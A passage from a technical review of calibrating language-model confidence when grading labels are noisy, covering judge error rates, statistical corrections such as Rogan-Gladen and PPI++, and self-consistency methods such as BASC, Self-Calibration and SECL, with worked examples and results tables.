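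### Distorted rankings of confidence scores

Before fitting a calibrator, someone has to choose a confidence score, usually by AUROC, and grading errors distort that choice too. If a grader's errors are unrelated to the score, every AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (u + v - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Here $u$ is the share of accepted answers that are truly correct and $v$ is the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. This is a simplified form of a result in Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. For exact match in the pilot by Feng and colleagues, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 26/74, or 0.35, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.61. All scores would still be in the right order, apart from sampling noise.

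The order changes when grading errors are related to the confidence score, and answer length often links them. The probability of a whole answer falls with every extra token, so long answers get low confidence. ROUGE-L, which grades by word overlap with a short reference, also marks long answers down. A correct but wordy answer can then have low confidence and a label of 0, and is wrongly counted as an error that the score detected. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence methods under seven graders, on four models and four data sets. Using answer length as the confidence score was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model judges, which agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

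A researcher could make an uncertainty method look better by picking a favorable grader. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately picked the most favorable grader for each of 14 methods. The method that uses the probability of an answer's least likely token ranked among the top three in 12.5% of tests under an average of several language-model judges, and in 50% under its most favorable grader. For the method that uses answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

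One way to reduce the effect of grading errors is to compute the AUROC separately under several judges, with different models and prompts, and average the results. Using four judges roughly halves the random variation in the estimate, and using more than ten adds little. Averaging cannot remove mistakes that the judges share, as Feng and colleagues point out, and judges share many. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one model made in grading answers from HealthBench, a set of health questions. Three other language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Across the study's data sets, the three models' joint verdict was never more accurate than the best single judge.

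### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single right label. For example, when asked whether one sentence follows from another, 60 people in 100 may say yes and 40 no. A grader that uses the majority view marks "yes" as correct. If a model always gives the majority answer on such questions, a calibrator fitted on these labels maps its confidence to 1, although a randomly chosen person would agree with it only 60% of the time. A confidence of 1 correctly predicts a match with the answer key but overstates the chance that a given reader will agree.

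In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature on ordinary single labels and another on the spread of human judgments, then scored both against that spread. The data sets were ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgments for each pair of sentences, and CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 for each picture. The temperature fitted on human judgments was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high in all nine combinations of model and data set, so the single-label temperature left the models too confident. The single-label temperature also gave a worse Brier score, by 0.079 on average for sentences and 0.003 for pictures. Isotonic regression gave much the same result.

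The language figure probably overstates the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on half of ChaosNLI, then tested both on the other half. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous sentence pairs, so only the second temperature was fitted to the same kind of question as the test. Fitting the first temperature to the majority labels of the same half as the second would have isolated the effect of the labels. The models were also small (at most 340 million parameters) and were right only 50 to 53% of the time on one part of ChaosNLI.

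A calibrator can be fitted to the spread of opinion with one judgment per question instead of 100. Log loss is linear in the label, so a judgment from one randomly chosen person gives the same expected loss as the full spread. In the example, six in ten such labels would be 1, and the fitted value would approach 0.6. Using the majority of three judgments as the label would instead give 0.65, and using the majority of 100 would give nearly 1.

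Labelers also disagree on questions that look purely factual. The two labelers in the FactForm test used the same written guide and looked up the facts themselves, yet one marked 113 answers incorrect and the other 88. On the 167 answers where FactForm and the judges had disagreed, the labelers' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.50, compared with 0.85 on the random sample.

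## Can grading errors be corrected statistically?

Statistical methods can correct grading errors if we know how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it accepts correct ones, and if neither rate changes with the confidence score. A short formula then converts the grader's labels into numbers that average to the true accuracy at every score. Calibrators fitted to those numbers can come close to calibrators fitted to true labels. Both conditions can fail when the grader is a language model, and a correction that uses the wrong rates can do more harm than leaving the labels alone.

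### Corrected labels

At a score where a share $m$ of the answers is correct, a grader with false-positive rate $a$ and true-positive rate $b$ accepts a share $a + (b-a)m$. Solving for $m$ undoes the bias, and the same step works on each single label $A$:

$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.85$, an accepted answer gets the corrected label 1.1875 and a rejected one gets −0.0625. Neither number is a probability, but the corrected labels equal the true labels on average. The grader accepts 85% of correct answers, so their average corrected label is $0.85 \times 1.1875 - 0.15 \times 0.0625 = 1$. The average for wrong answers is 0. At a score where 90% of answers are correct, the raw labels average 0.77 and the corrected ones average 0.90.

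Corrected labels vary more than raw ones because the correction divides by $b - a$, which multiplies the variance by $1/(b-a)^2$, or about 1.56 here. The table shows how many graded answers one bin needs for a typical error of 0.05 when the true accuracy is 0.8 and the error rates are known exactly. The last three rows use the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured.

| Grader | $a$ | $b$ | $1/(b-a)^2$ | Answers per bin |
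|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Example above | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.56 | 134 |
| Language-model judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.802 | 1.66 | 152 |
| Exact match, concise answers | 0 | 0.58 | 2.97 | 296 |
| Exact match, longer answers | 0.010 | 0.179 | 35 | 1,740 |

Automatic grading takes little effort, so needing 134 answers instead of 64 is a minor drawback. With a weak grader, the more serious problem is that small errors in the rates cause large errors in the result. If $b$ is off by 0.02, the estimated accuracy moves by 0.02 for the grader in the example and by about 0.1 for exact match on longer answers.

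### Learning the rates from people

The direct way to learn $a$ and $b$ is to have people grade some of the answers that the grader has already marked. Any error in the estimated rates then carries over to every calibrated value. If $b$ is 0.85 and people check 50 correct answers, their estimate of $b$ is typically off by 0.05. An estimate of 0.80 would turn a true accuracy of 0.90 into 0.96, however many answers the grader marks.

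Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to a model's accuracy on a whole test set, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If a judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of the answers, the corrected accuracy is $(\hat p - a)/(b - a)$. When $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, the raw share $\hat p$ is too high if the true accuracy is below 0.75 and too low if it is above. The difference between any two models' raw shares is also 60% of the difference between their true accuracies.

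This correction can waste human labels. It uses them only to learn the judge's rates, although they also measure the model's accuracy directly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares it with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human label, and the bracket is the judge's acceptance rate on all answers minus its rate on the human-graded sample. If the judge accepts 60% of the sample but 58% of all answers, the sample probably has a slightly higher share of correct answers than the full set, so the estimate moves down. The factor $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the estimate's variance.

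Suppose that two thirds of a model's answers are correct, people have graded a random 200, and the judge has graded a very large number. The variance formulas give 95% intervals of these widths:

| Judge | Human labels alone | Corrected judge labels | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.30$, $b = 0.90$ | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.103 |
| $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.85$ | 0.131 | 0.110 | 0.084 |

With the weaker judge, simply averaging the 200 human labels beats the correction. PPI++ gives the narrowest interval in both rows.

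The correction is more useful for fitting a calibrator. With ten equal bins, 200 human labels leave 20 per bin, so if a bin's accuracy is 0.8, the typical error in estimating it is 0.09. The correction uses all 200 labels to estimate $a$ and $b$, which apply to every bin. With the better judge and plenty of judged answers, the typical error in that bin falls to about 0.03. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the human-graded sample and the set being corrected differ in accuracy, as score bins do, as long as the judge's two rates are the same in both.

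### Learning the rates from several graders

Without human labels, one grader's verdicts aren't enough to estimate its error rates. A grader would accept 77% of answers if it were perfect and 77% were correct, but also if it had the error rates in the example and 90% were correct. Hanada and Futami prove that two graders are enough if their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, and if the answers fall into two score groups with different accuracies. The idea goes back to Hui and Walter's (1980) work on diagnostic tests.

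Suppose that 90% of high-score answers and 50% of low-score answers are correct. One grader has rates of 0.05 and 0.85, and the other 0.10 and 0.90. A researcher who knows none of this observes six numbers:

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 accepts | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Grader 2 accepts | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Both accept | 0.689 | 0.385 |

1. Compare the groups. Each grader's acceptance rate is 0.32 higher for high scores. That rise equals the grader's gap $b - a$ times the difference $d$ in accuracy between the groups. The product of the two rises, 0.1024, is therefore the product of the two gaps times $d^2$.
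2. Measure agreement within each group by subtracting the product of the two acceptance rates from the rate at which both accept. This gives 0.0576 for high scores and 0.160 for low scores. If the graders share nothing but the truth, each number equals the product of the two gaps times $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's accuracy.
3. Divide by 0.1024 to remove the gaps. Then $\mu(1-\mu)$ is $0.5625\,d^2$ in the high group and $1.5625\,d^2$ in the low group. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 solve both equations.
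4. Recover the rates. Each gap is $0.32/0.4 = 0.8$, so grader 1 has $a = 0.77 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.05$, and grader 2 has $a = 0.10$.

The equations have a second, symmetric solution in which both graders accept wrong answers more often than right ones, so the researcher has to assume that they don't. The score must separate right answers from wrong ones, but it need not be calibrated. With a score as uninformative as Gemma3-1B's stated confidence, step 3 would divide by a number close to zero.

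With three graders, the score groups are unnecessary. The graders' verdicts can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so seven of the shares are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, the overall accuracy and two rates for each grader. Hanada and Futami estimate these with an algorithm that alternates between computing how likely each answer is to be correct under the current rates and recomputing the rates from those probabilities. A version that also uses the score groups was more accurate in their tests.

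### Fitting and testing with corrected labels

For temperature and Platt scaling, Hanada and Futami put the corrected label into the ordinary log loss:

$$-U \ln p - (1-U)\ln(1-p)$$

Because log loss is linear in the label, its expected value with corrected labels equals the loss that true labels would give. Individual terms can be negative. For example, an accepted answer with a probability of 0.9 and a corrected label of 1.19 has a loss of −0.31. The fitted parameters can therefore grow without bound, so Hanada and Futami keep them within fixed limits. Their guarantee covers log loss, but ECE may still rise.

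Histogram binning averages the corrected labels in each bin and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. If the grader in the example accepts 90% of the answers in a bin, the corrected average is 1.06, and the calibrator returns 1. Hanada and Futami prove a bound on the calibration error of this version.

The same averages give a corrected ECE, which compares the mean corrected label in each bin with the mean confidence. This correction removes the grader's bias but not the upward bias that ordinary ECE has on small samples. In a simulation with three graders and a perfectly calibrated score, corrected ECE was off by 0.013 on average with 8,000 answers, and by 0.020 when half of the answers were used to estimate the rates and the other half to compute ECE.

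Hanada and Futami first tested recalibration on data generated from a known formula, with two simulated graders and 12,000 examples. Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.114 to 0.093 when fitted to the graders' averaged raw labels, to 0.010 with corrected labels and to 0.006 with true labels. Temperature scaling reached 0.066 with both corrected and true labels, so its remaining error came from the shape of its curve.

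The table adds the corrected versions to Hanada and Futami's tests on tabular data and CIFAR-10N. ECE is measured against the original labels. The tabular figures are averages over the data sets, six kinds of classifier and two to four simulated graders, whose error rates the algorithm had to estimate. The CIFAR-10N task was to tell pictures of animals from pictures of vehicles.

| Average ECE | Tabular, raw labels | Tabular, corrected | Pictures, raw labels | Pictures, corrected |
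|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Platt scaling | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Histogram binning | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.044 | 0.005 |

With corrected labels, every method did better on average than no recalibration. The only method that did worse on any individual data set was corrected temperature scaling, which raised ECE from 0.107 to 0.121 on MEPS, a set of medical survey data.

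The simulated graders in the tabular test made independent errors at fixed rates, as the method assumes. The picture test is more informative because people's mistakes there depend on the image. When ECE was computed against the averaged human labels, histogram binning looked far better without correction (0.0045) than with it (0.043), the reverse of the true order. The corrected ECE was 0.047 for uncorrected binning and 0.005 for corrected binning, close to the true values of 0.044 and 0.005.

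### Temperature scaling with a known noise level

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) studies image classifiers with many classes. It assumes that a known share $\epsilon$ of the labels has been replaced with a random other class out of $k$, so the same bias formula applies with $b = 1 - \epsilon$ and $a = \epsilon/(k-1)$. The method groups predictions by confidence, corrects each group's accuracy, and picks the temperature that brings average confidence closest to the corrected accuracies. The table gives one network's calibration error on three sets of medical images after Penso corrupted 20% of the labels.

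| | ChestX-ray14 | HAM10000 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.115 |
| Temperature from noisy labels | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.130 |
| Temperature from noisy labels, corrected | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Temperature from true labels | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

The uncorrected fit chose too high a temperature, which rose steadily as Penso increased the noise from 0 to 40%.

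Penso's method failed when the estimate of the noise level was poor. In a second experiment, he estimated the noise level while training the network on noisy labels from ChestX-ray14. More than 60% of the images in that dataset belong to one class, "no finding", and Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate noise from such unbalanced data. With 5% of the labels wrong, the corrected temperature gave a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.059 for the uncorrected one. After he removed the dominant class, the correction helped at every noise level.

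The method could suit a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key has a known error rate. But the wrong answers in a key are probably often plausible ones, which a model is also more likely to choose. The true $a$ would then be higher than $\epsilon/(k-1)$, and the correction would overstate accuracy.

### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither error rates nor extra graders. The method, LWCal, fits isotonic regression but gives a label less weight if the model's own score contradicts it. To set the weight, it computes the log loss of each label under the raw score, subtracts the median loss, divides by the typical spread of the losses, and converts the result to a weight between 0.05 and 1. A variant called Gated-LWCal moves back towards the raw score when more than 29% of the labels disagree with the model's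 prediction.

The tests of LWCal and its gated variant used random forests on nine small yes-or-no tasks, with labels flipped at random. With 10% of labels wrong, LWCal had an ECE of 0.053, compared with 0.085 for ordinary isotonic regression and 0.158 for the raw scores. With 20% wrong, the figures were 0.074, 0.151 and 0.197. With 40% wrong, LWCal did worse than the raw scores on both ECE (0.198 against 0.185) and log loss (0.700 against 0.594). When the noise mostly turned positive labels into negative ones, as a strict grader does, LWCal's log loss was 0.450, compared with 0.428 for the raw scores and 0.410 for the gated variant.

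LWCal assumes that a label is probably wrong when it contradicts a confident score. For an overconfident language model, such labels are often right. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, 60% of the answers are correct, and the grader makes no mistakes. The formula gives each correct answer a weight of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, and the calibrator returns 0.94 instead of 0.60. The gated variant returns 0.949, since the labels contradict the scores for 40% of the answers. The random forests separated the two classes well, with an AUROC of 0.90, whereas the four models in Shen's table had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.66.

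### Judges whose error rates differ between models

Measuring a judge's rates requires human labels, and reusing those rates for every model the judge grades would reduce the number needed. Fiedler tested this reuse on two MMLU-Pro subjects, with two judges and two models. The table shows each judge's gap $b - a$ on each model's answers.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
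| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

The differences between the two models could be due to chance in mathematics but not in biology, where both judges did much worse on Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large showed the same weakness as Gemma 4, so similarity between a judge and a model from the same family can't fully explain it.

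Suppose the biology judge, Gemma 4, errs equally often in both directions, and a researcher corrects Gemma 3's accuracy using the judge's rates measured on Qwen's answers. A true accuracy of 0.80 would then be estimated as 0.60. Fiedler shows that this kind of bias grows in proportion to $1/(b-a)$. In biology, using the same rates for both models gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive. In simulations with a gap of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the judge's raw verdicts. A calibrator therefore needs rates measured on answers from the model it will be used on.

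### Errors that depend on the score

The correction assumes that the grader rejects the same fraction of correct answers at every confidence score, and accepts the same fraction of wrong ones. Long or paraphrased answers can break this assumption, as the results for word-overlap graders suggest. In the earlier example, exact match accepts 80% of correct answers at a high score and 40% at a low one, and the true accuracies are 0.9 and 0.6. With equally many answers at each score, the average true-positive rate is 0.64. Dividing the measured accuracies of 0.72 and 0.24 by this rate gives 1.13 and 0.38. These average to 0.75, the true overall accuracy, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal that both points on the curve are wrong.

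A human-graded sample that covers the range of scores can test the assumption by comparing the grader's rates on high and low scores. A difference between 0.8 and 0.4 is obvious with 50 correct answers in each group, but detecting one between 0.85 and 0.75 with 80% probability takes about 250 in each group. If the rates differ, the correction needs separate rates for each group.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

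If a grader's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the accuracies it measures, even when its errors are related to those of other graders. If the rates are estimated from the agreement between graders, the correction relies on their errors being independent. Suppose that two judges always give the same verdict. The two-group calculation then gives $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the correction leaves the biased accuracies unchanged. Judges trained on similar data fall somewhere between this case and independence. In the HealthBench comparison, three language models gave the same wrong verdict twice as often as chance predicts. With three graders, the fit can't reveal this dependence, because seven observed shares usually fit seven unknowns exactly. Four graders give 15 shares for nine unknowns, so a poor fit can serve as a warning.

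Hanada and Futami prove that any fixed rule for combining verdicts behaves like a single grader with its own rates of accepting wrong and correct answers, so a majority vote is still biased. For example, if three independent graders each accept 5% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones, their majority vote accepts 0.7% and 93.9%, and a true accuracy of 0.90 is measured as 0.85. But people can estimate the vote's rates by checking it on a sample of answers, and correcting with those rates doesn't require the graders to be independent.

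## Can a model's own repeated answers replace correctness labels?

Repeated answers can partly replace correctness labels. An answer that a model gives repeatedly is more likely to be correct, so a researcher can fit a calibrator to that agreement without grading any answers. The resulting confidence can come close to that of a calibrator fitted on labels, especially in mathematics. But the confidence is wrong when the model keeps making the same mistake, and sampling more answers does not correct it.

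### Majority vote, agreement rate and the model's own verdict

Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times and gives "1912" six times, "1911" three times and "1921" once. Each answer can receive a pseudo-label, a substitute for a correctness label that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

- **Majority vote** gives 1 to "1912" and 0 to the other two.
- **The agreement rate** gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It estimates self-consistency, the probability that a fresh sample gives the same answer.
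- **The model's own verdict** comes from a new prompt that asks whether the answer is correct. The pseudo-label is the probability of the token "Yes" or "True", and it could be 0.8 for all three answers.

Majority vote exaggerates confidence even when each answer's agreement rate equals its probability of being right. Suppose a model answers "1912" six times out of ten, "1911" three times and "1921" once, and these answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. An answer drawn at random from the ten is right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. The agreement rates of such draws also average 0.46, but their majority-vote labels average 0.6, because the vote labels every "1912" correct and every other answer wrong.

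*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested three measures of agreement on eleven models and nine reasoning data sets. The measures had lower calibration error than existing methods applied after training, and larger samples improved them further. Instruction-tuned models were harder to calibrate. The drawback is that the model has to answer every question many times whenever it is in use. The methods below do most of the extra work in advance or on only some of the questions.

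### One extra answer per question

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, sample repeatedly only while fitting the calibrator. In the first version of the paper, they sampled 100 responses to each calibration question and fitted a small model to the agreement rates. The revision replaces this with Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), which needs only two responses per question. The paper's ICML 2026 listing has the first version's abstract, so the conference paper and BASC are two stages of the same work.

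BASC works as follows.

1. Sample one answer to each unlabeled question, with the settings that the model will have in use.
2. Sample a second answer, and record $B = 1$ if it matches the first and $B = 0$ if it doesn't. In mathematics the two must be identical. For other questions, a small language model checks whether each answer implies the other.
3. On one part of the questions, train a logistic regression to predict $B$ from the model's internal activations at the end of the first response. Its output is a raw score. An existing score could take its place.
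4. On the remaining questions, fit isotonic regression to the raw scores and the values of $B$.
5. In use, sample one answer, compute its raw score, and look up the confidence on the fitted steps.

If the model would repeat an answer 70% of the time, $B$ is 1 with probability 0.7, so a single value of $B$ reveals little about that question. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise. Isotonic regression does this by pooling questions with similar scores. If 72 of 100 second answers match in one pool, it assigns that pool a confidence of 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.045.

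Spreading the same number of samples over more questions also gives a more accurate estimate of average agreement. If agreement averages 0.72 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, taking two responses for each of 400 questions gives a typical error of 0.022 in the estimated average. Taking ten for each of 80 questions also uses 800 responses, but the typical error is 0.036. For 400 calibration questions, BASC needs 800 responses, while the first version needed 40,000.

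BASC also removes a mismatch between training and use. The first version was trained only on responses that gave the most common answer, but in use the model sometimes gives a less common one. In BASC, the first answer is generated the same way as the answers in use.

### What the guarantee covers

Given a question and an answer, the expected value of $B$ is exactly the self-consistency $S$. A calibrator's error measured against $B$ therefore equals its error measured against $S$, even though nobody observes $S$ for any question. Zollo and colleagues combine this with an earlier theorem on isotonic regression. With $n$ questions in step 4, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

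$$\text{calibration error against } S \;\le\; K\,n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)}$$

$K$ is a constant that does not depend on the data. The theorem doesn't assume that agreement rises with the raw score, whereas Li and Yang's faster rate for isotonic regression requires that kind of assumption.

The bound shows that the error eventually goes to zero, but it isn't very informative for samples of realistic size. If $K$ were 1, the bound for 200 questions at 95% confidence would be 1.19, and no calibration error can exceed 1. The guarantee also doesn't ensure a useful score. If the raw score were pure noise, BASC would give nearly every answer the average agreement rate, which is calibrated but can't separate good answers from bad ones. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only agreement, not correctness.

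### Results on 36 combinations of model and task

The numbers below are for the first version of the method, with 100 samples per calibration question. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and PolyMath, the latter in eight languages) and three sets of short questions (SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions). Three models did not reliably follow the answer format on the short questions, which left 36 combinations of model and dataset. Each result is an average over 200 random splits of 1,000 questions into 400 for fitting and 600 for testing.

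The table uses a root-mean-square version of ECE, which is never lower than the ordinary one on the same bins.

| | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, Brier | Short questions, ECE | Short questions, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Token probabilities, answer only | 0.182 | 0.147 | 0.455 | 0.447 |
| Stated confidence | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.421 | 0.410 |
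| Calibrator fitted to agreement | 0.075 | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.208 |
| Agreement of 100 samples on each test question | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.194 |
| Platt scaling of token probabilities, with labels | 0.058 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.211 |

The calibrator beat every other method that needs neither labels nor repeated sampling at inference time. Its highest ECE across the 36 combinations was lower than the average ECE of any of those methods. It did nearly as well with activations from a different model, Gemma3-4B, so the method works for models available only through an online service. With five samples per question instead of 100, its ECE was still less than half that of the best unlabeled alternative.

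Most of the gain comes from getting the average level of confidence right. If each model's confidence were always equal to its true accuracy on the data set, the Brier score would be about 0.114 in mathematics and 0.226 on the short questions, calculated from the models' accuracies. The calibrator's scores of 0.102 and 0.208 are only slightly better, but it was fitted without the labels needed to know those accuracies. On the short questions, it also had a lower ECE than the agreement rates it was fitted to, although its Brier score was worse. The ECE is probably lower because the calibrator's coarser scores group answers whose agreement rates are too high with answers whose rates are too low, so the errors cancel.

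Zollo and colleagues fitted the calibrator on one kind of question and tested it on another, using only models with at least 4 billion parameters.

| Change between fitting and testing | Calibrator, ECE | Calibrator, Brier | Token probabilities, ECE | Token probabilities, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages in PolyMath | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Between GSM8K and PolyMath | 0.095 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.121 |
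| Between the three sets of short questions | 0.134 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.301 |

The calibrator kept its lead, though only by a small margin between the two mathematics sets. On the short questions, its Brier score was 0.232, about the same as the 0.233 from always predicting the true accuracy. After the change of data set, the calibrator's scores were still useful for estimating the overall error rate but added little information about individual answers.

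Two choices in BASC seem to matter little. In tests on two models, the results hardly changed when the temperature for sampling the second answers varied between 0.5 and 0.9. Requiring identical wording on the short questions gave about the same calibration as checking for the same meaning.

### Training the model to predict its own agreement

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds the agreement signal into the language model. Its method combines agreement with the model's own verdict.

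1. Sample several responses to each of 18,000 questions, 2,000 from each of nine data sets.
2. After each response, ask "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" and record the probability of "Yes".
3. Group the responses by answer. The target for an answer is the sum of the "Yes" probabilities in its group, divided by the sum over all responses. If seven responses give one answer with a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and three give another with 0.6, the target for the first answer is 6.3/8.1, or 0.78, compared with a plain agreement rate of 0.70.
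4. Train the model until its "Yes" probability is close to the target. At the same time, train it to reproduce the responses with high targets.

In use, the model writes one response and then answers the yes-or-no question, which takes about as much computation as generating ten more tokens. Huang and colleagues tested three models on six data sets, three of which were not in the training data. ECE fell for every model on every data set. Averaged over the data sets, it fell from 0.158 to 0.072 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.708 to 0.136 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.282 to 0.130 for a small DeepSeek model.

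Qwen's starting ECE is so high because the model was severely underconfident. On GSM8K it answered 89% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.87, so the probability of "Yes" must have been close to zero for most of its correct answers. A constant confidence score would also have corrected most of that error. AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, is a stricter test, and it fell in five of the 18 cases. For the DeepSeek model on MathQA, it dropped from 0.789 to 0.661.

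Self-Calibration also changes the model's answers, so it is not recalibration in the strict sense. Qwen's accuracy on MathQA rose from 50% to 64%. ECE before and after training is therefore measured on different answers, and part of its change may come from the change in accuracy.

### Training on the model's own verdict while it is in use

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) use the model's true-or-false verdict on an answer instead of repeated answers to the question. Their method, SECL, relies on the observation that the probability a model assigns to "True" is often better calibrated than the confidence it states.

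For each question, the model gives an answer and a confidence digit from 0 to 9. SECL then computes the probability of "True" for that answer and for several alternatives, and turns these into relative weights that add up to 1. It compares several answers because models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown. If the stated confidence and the answer's weight are more than one digit apart, a small update to the model moves the stated confidence towards the weight. Each update caps the difference at 0.15 and aims for half of that. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a weight of 0.30, the next target is 0.825.

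SECL saves computation by updating the model only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the uncertainty in the model's output shifts. The updates change about 0.01 to 0.02% of the parameters and accumulate over time. Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, and trained on 6 to 26% of the questions.

| | Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-2B | Phi 3.5-Mini |
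|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.170 | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.251 |
| ECE, verdict signal | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| ECE, after SECL | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.510 | 0.684 | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| AUROC, verdict signal | 0.694 | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| AUROC, after SECL | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.548 | 0.521 |

SECL had lower ECE than its own training signal for all four models, and its ECE was close to that of temperature scaling with 1,600 labels for three of them. But it lost much of the signal's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and for three of the models AUROC was lower after training than before. In the order of the table, SECL's Brier scores were 0.241, 0.222, 0.254 and 0.251, while a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy would have scored 0.244, 0.229, 0.250 and 0.222. SECL's Brier score was therefore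 slightly better than the constant's for the two Llama models and worse for the other two.

SECL also depends on labels more than its description suggests. A temperature controls how sharply the signal favors one answer over the alternatives. Hedna and colleagues set it for each model after exploratory runs, and their value always has the lowest ECE, which can't be computed without labels. For Llama 3.2-3B, the signal's ECE is 0.065 at a temperature of 0.7 but 0.169 at 1.5, and the latter is about the same as the ECE of the model's stated confidence. The method also needs a model whose verdict is better than its stated confidence, and checking this requires labels too. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the verdict was worse at every temperature tested.

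Hedna and colleagues also tried training SECL on the agreement among ten samples. The ECE of Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, which they attribute to agreement being overconfident. But when they used agreement directly as a confidence score, its ECE was only 0.093 and its AUROC was 0.728, the highest they report for that model in this comparison. Overconfidence in the signal therefore can't explain most of the rise in ECE, and the way SECL trains on that signal is a more likely cause.

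### Mistakes that the model repeats

A calibrator fitted to agreement can go wrong in two places, and Zollo and colleagues separate them in a bound. Let $C$ be the calibrated confidence, $S$ the self-consistency and $y$ the correctness label:

$$\text{error against } y \;\le\; \text{error against } S \;+\; E\,\bigl|E[\,y - S \mid C\,]\bigr|$$

The last term is the gap between accuracy and agreement at each confidence level. Adding unlabeled questions reduces the error against $S$ but does not change this gap.

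Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each of which it would repeat 90% of the time. Sixty are correct, and forty state a popular myth that was common in the training data. BASC counts 90 matches in 100 and returns a confidence of 0.9, but the accuracy is 0.6. With 10,000 such questions, the sampling error in the match rate falls from 0.03 to 0.003, but the calibrated confidence is still 0.3 too high. The Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6. A user who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would expect at most one in five to be wrong, but two in five are wrong.

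No method that uses only the model's samples can solve this. If the forty myths were all true, accuracy would be 1.0, but the model's samples would be the same, and so would any confidence computed from them.

The other pseudo-labels can fail in the same way. Majority vote labels all 100 answers correct. Self-Calibration makes the error slightly larger if the model also gives its myths a high "Yes" probability. For example, nine responses with a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and one with 0.4 produce a target of 0.955.

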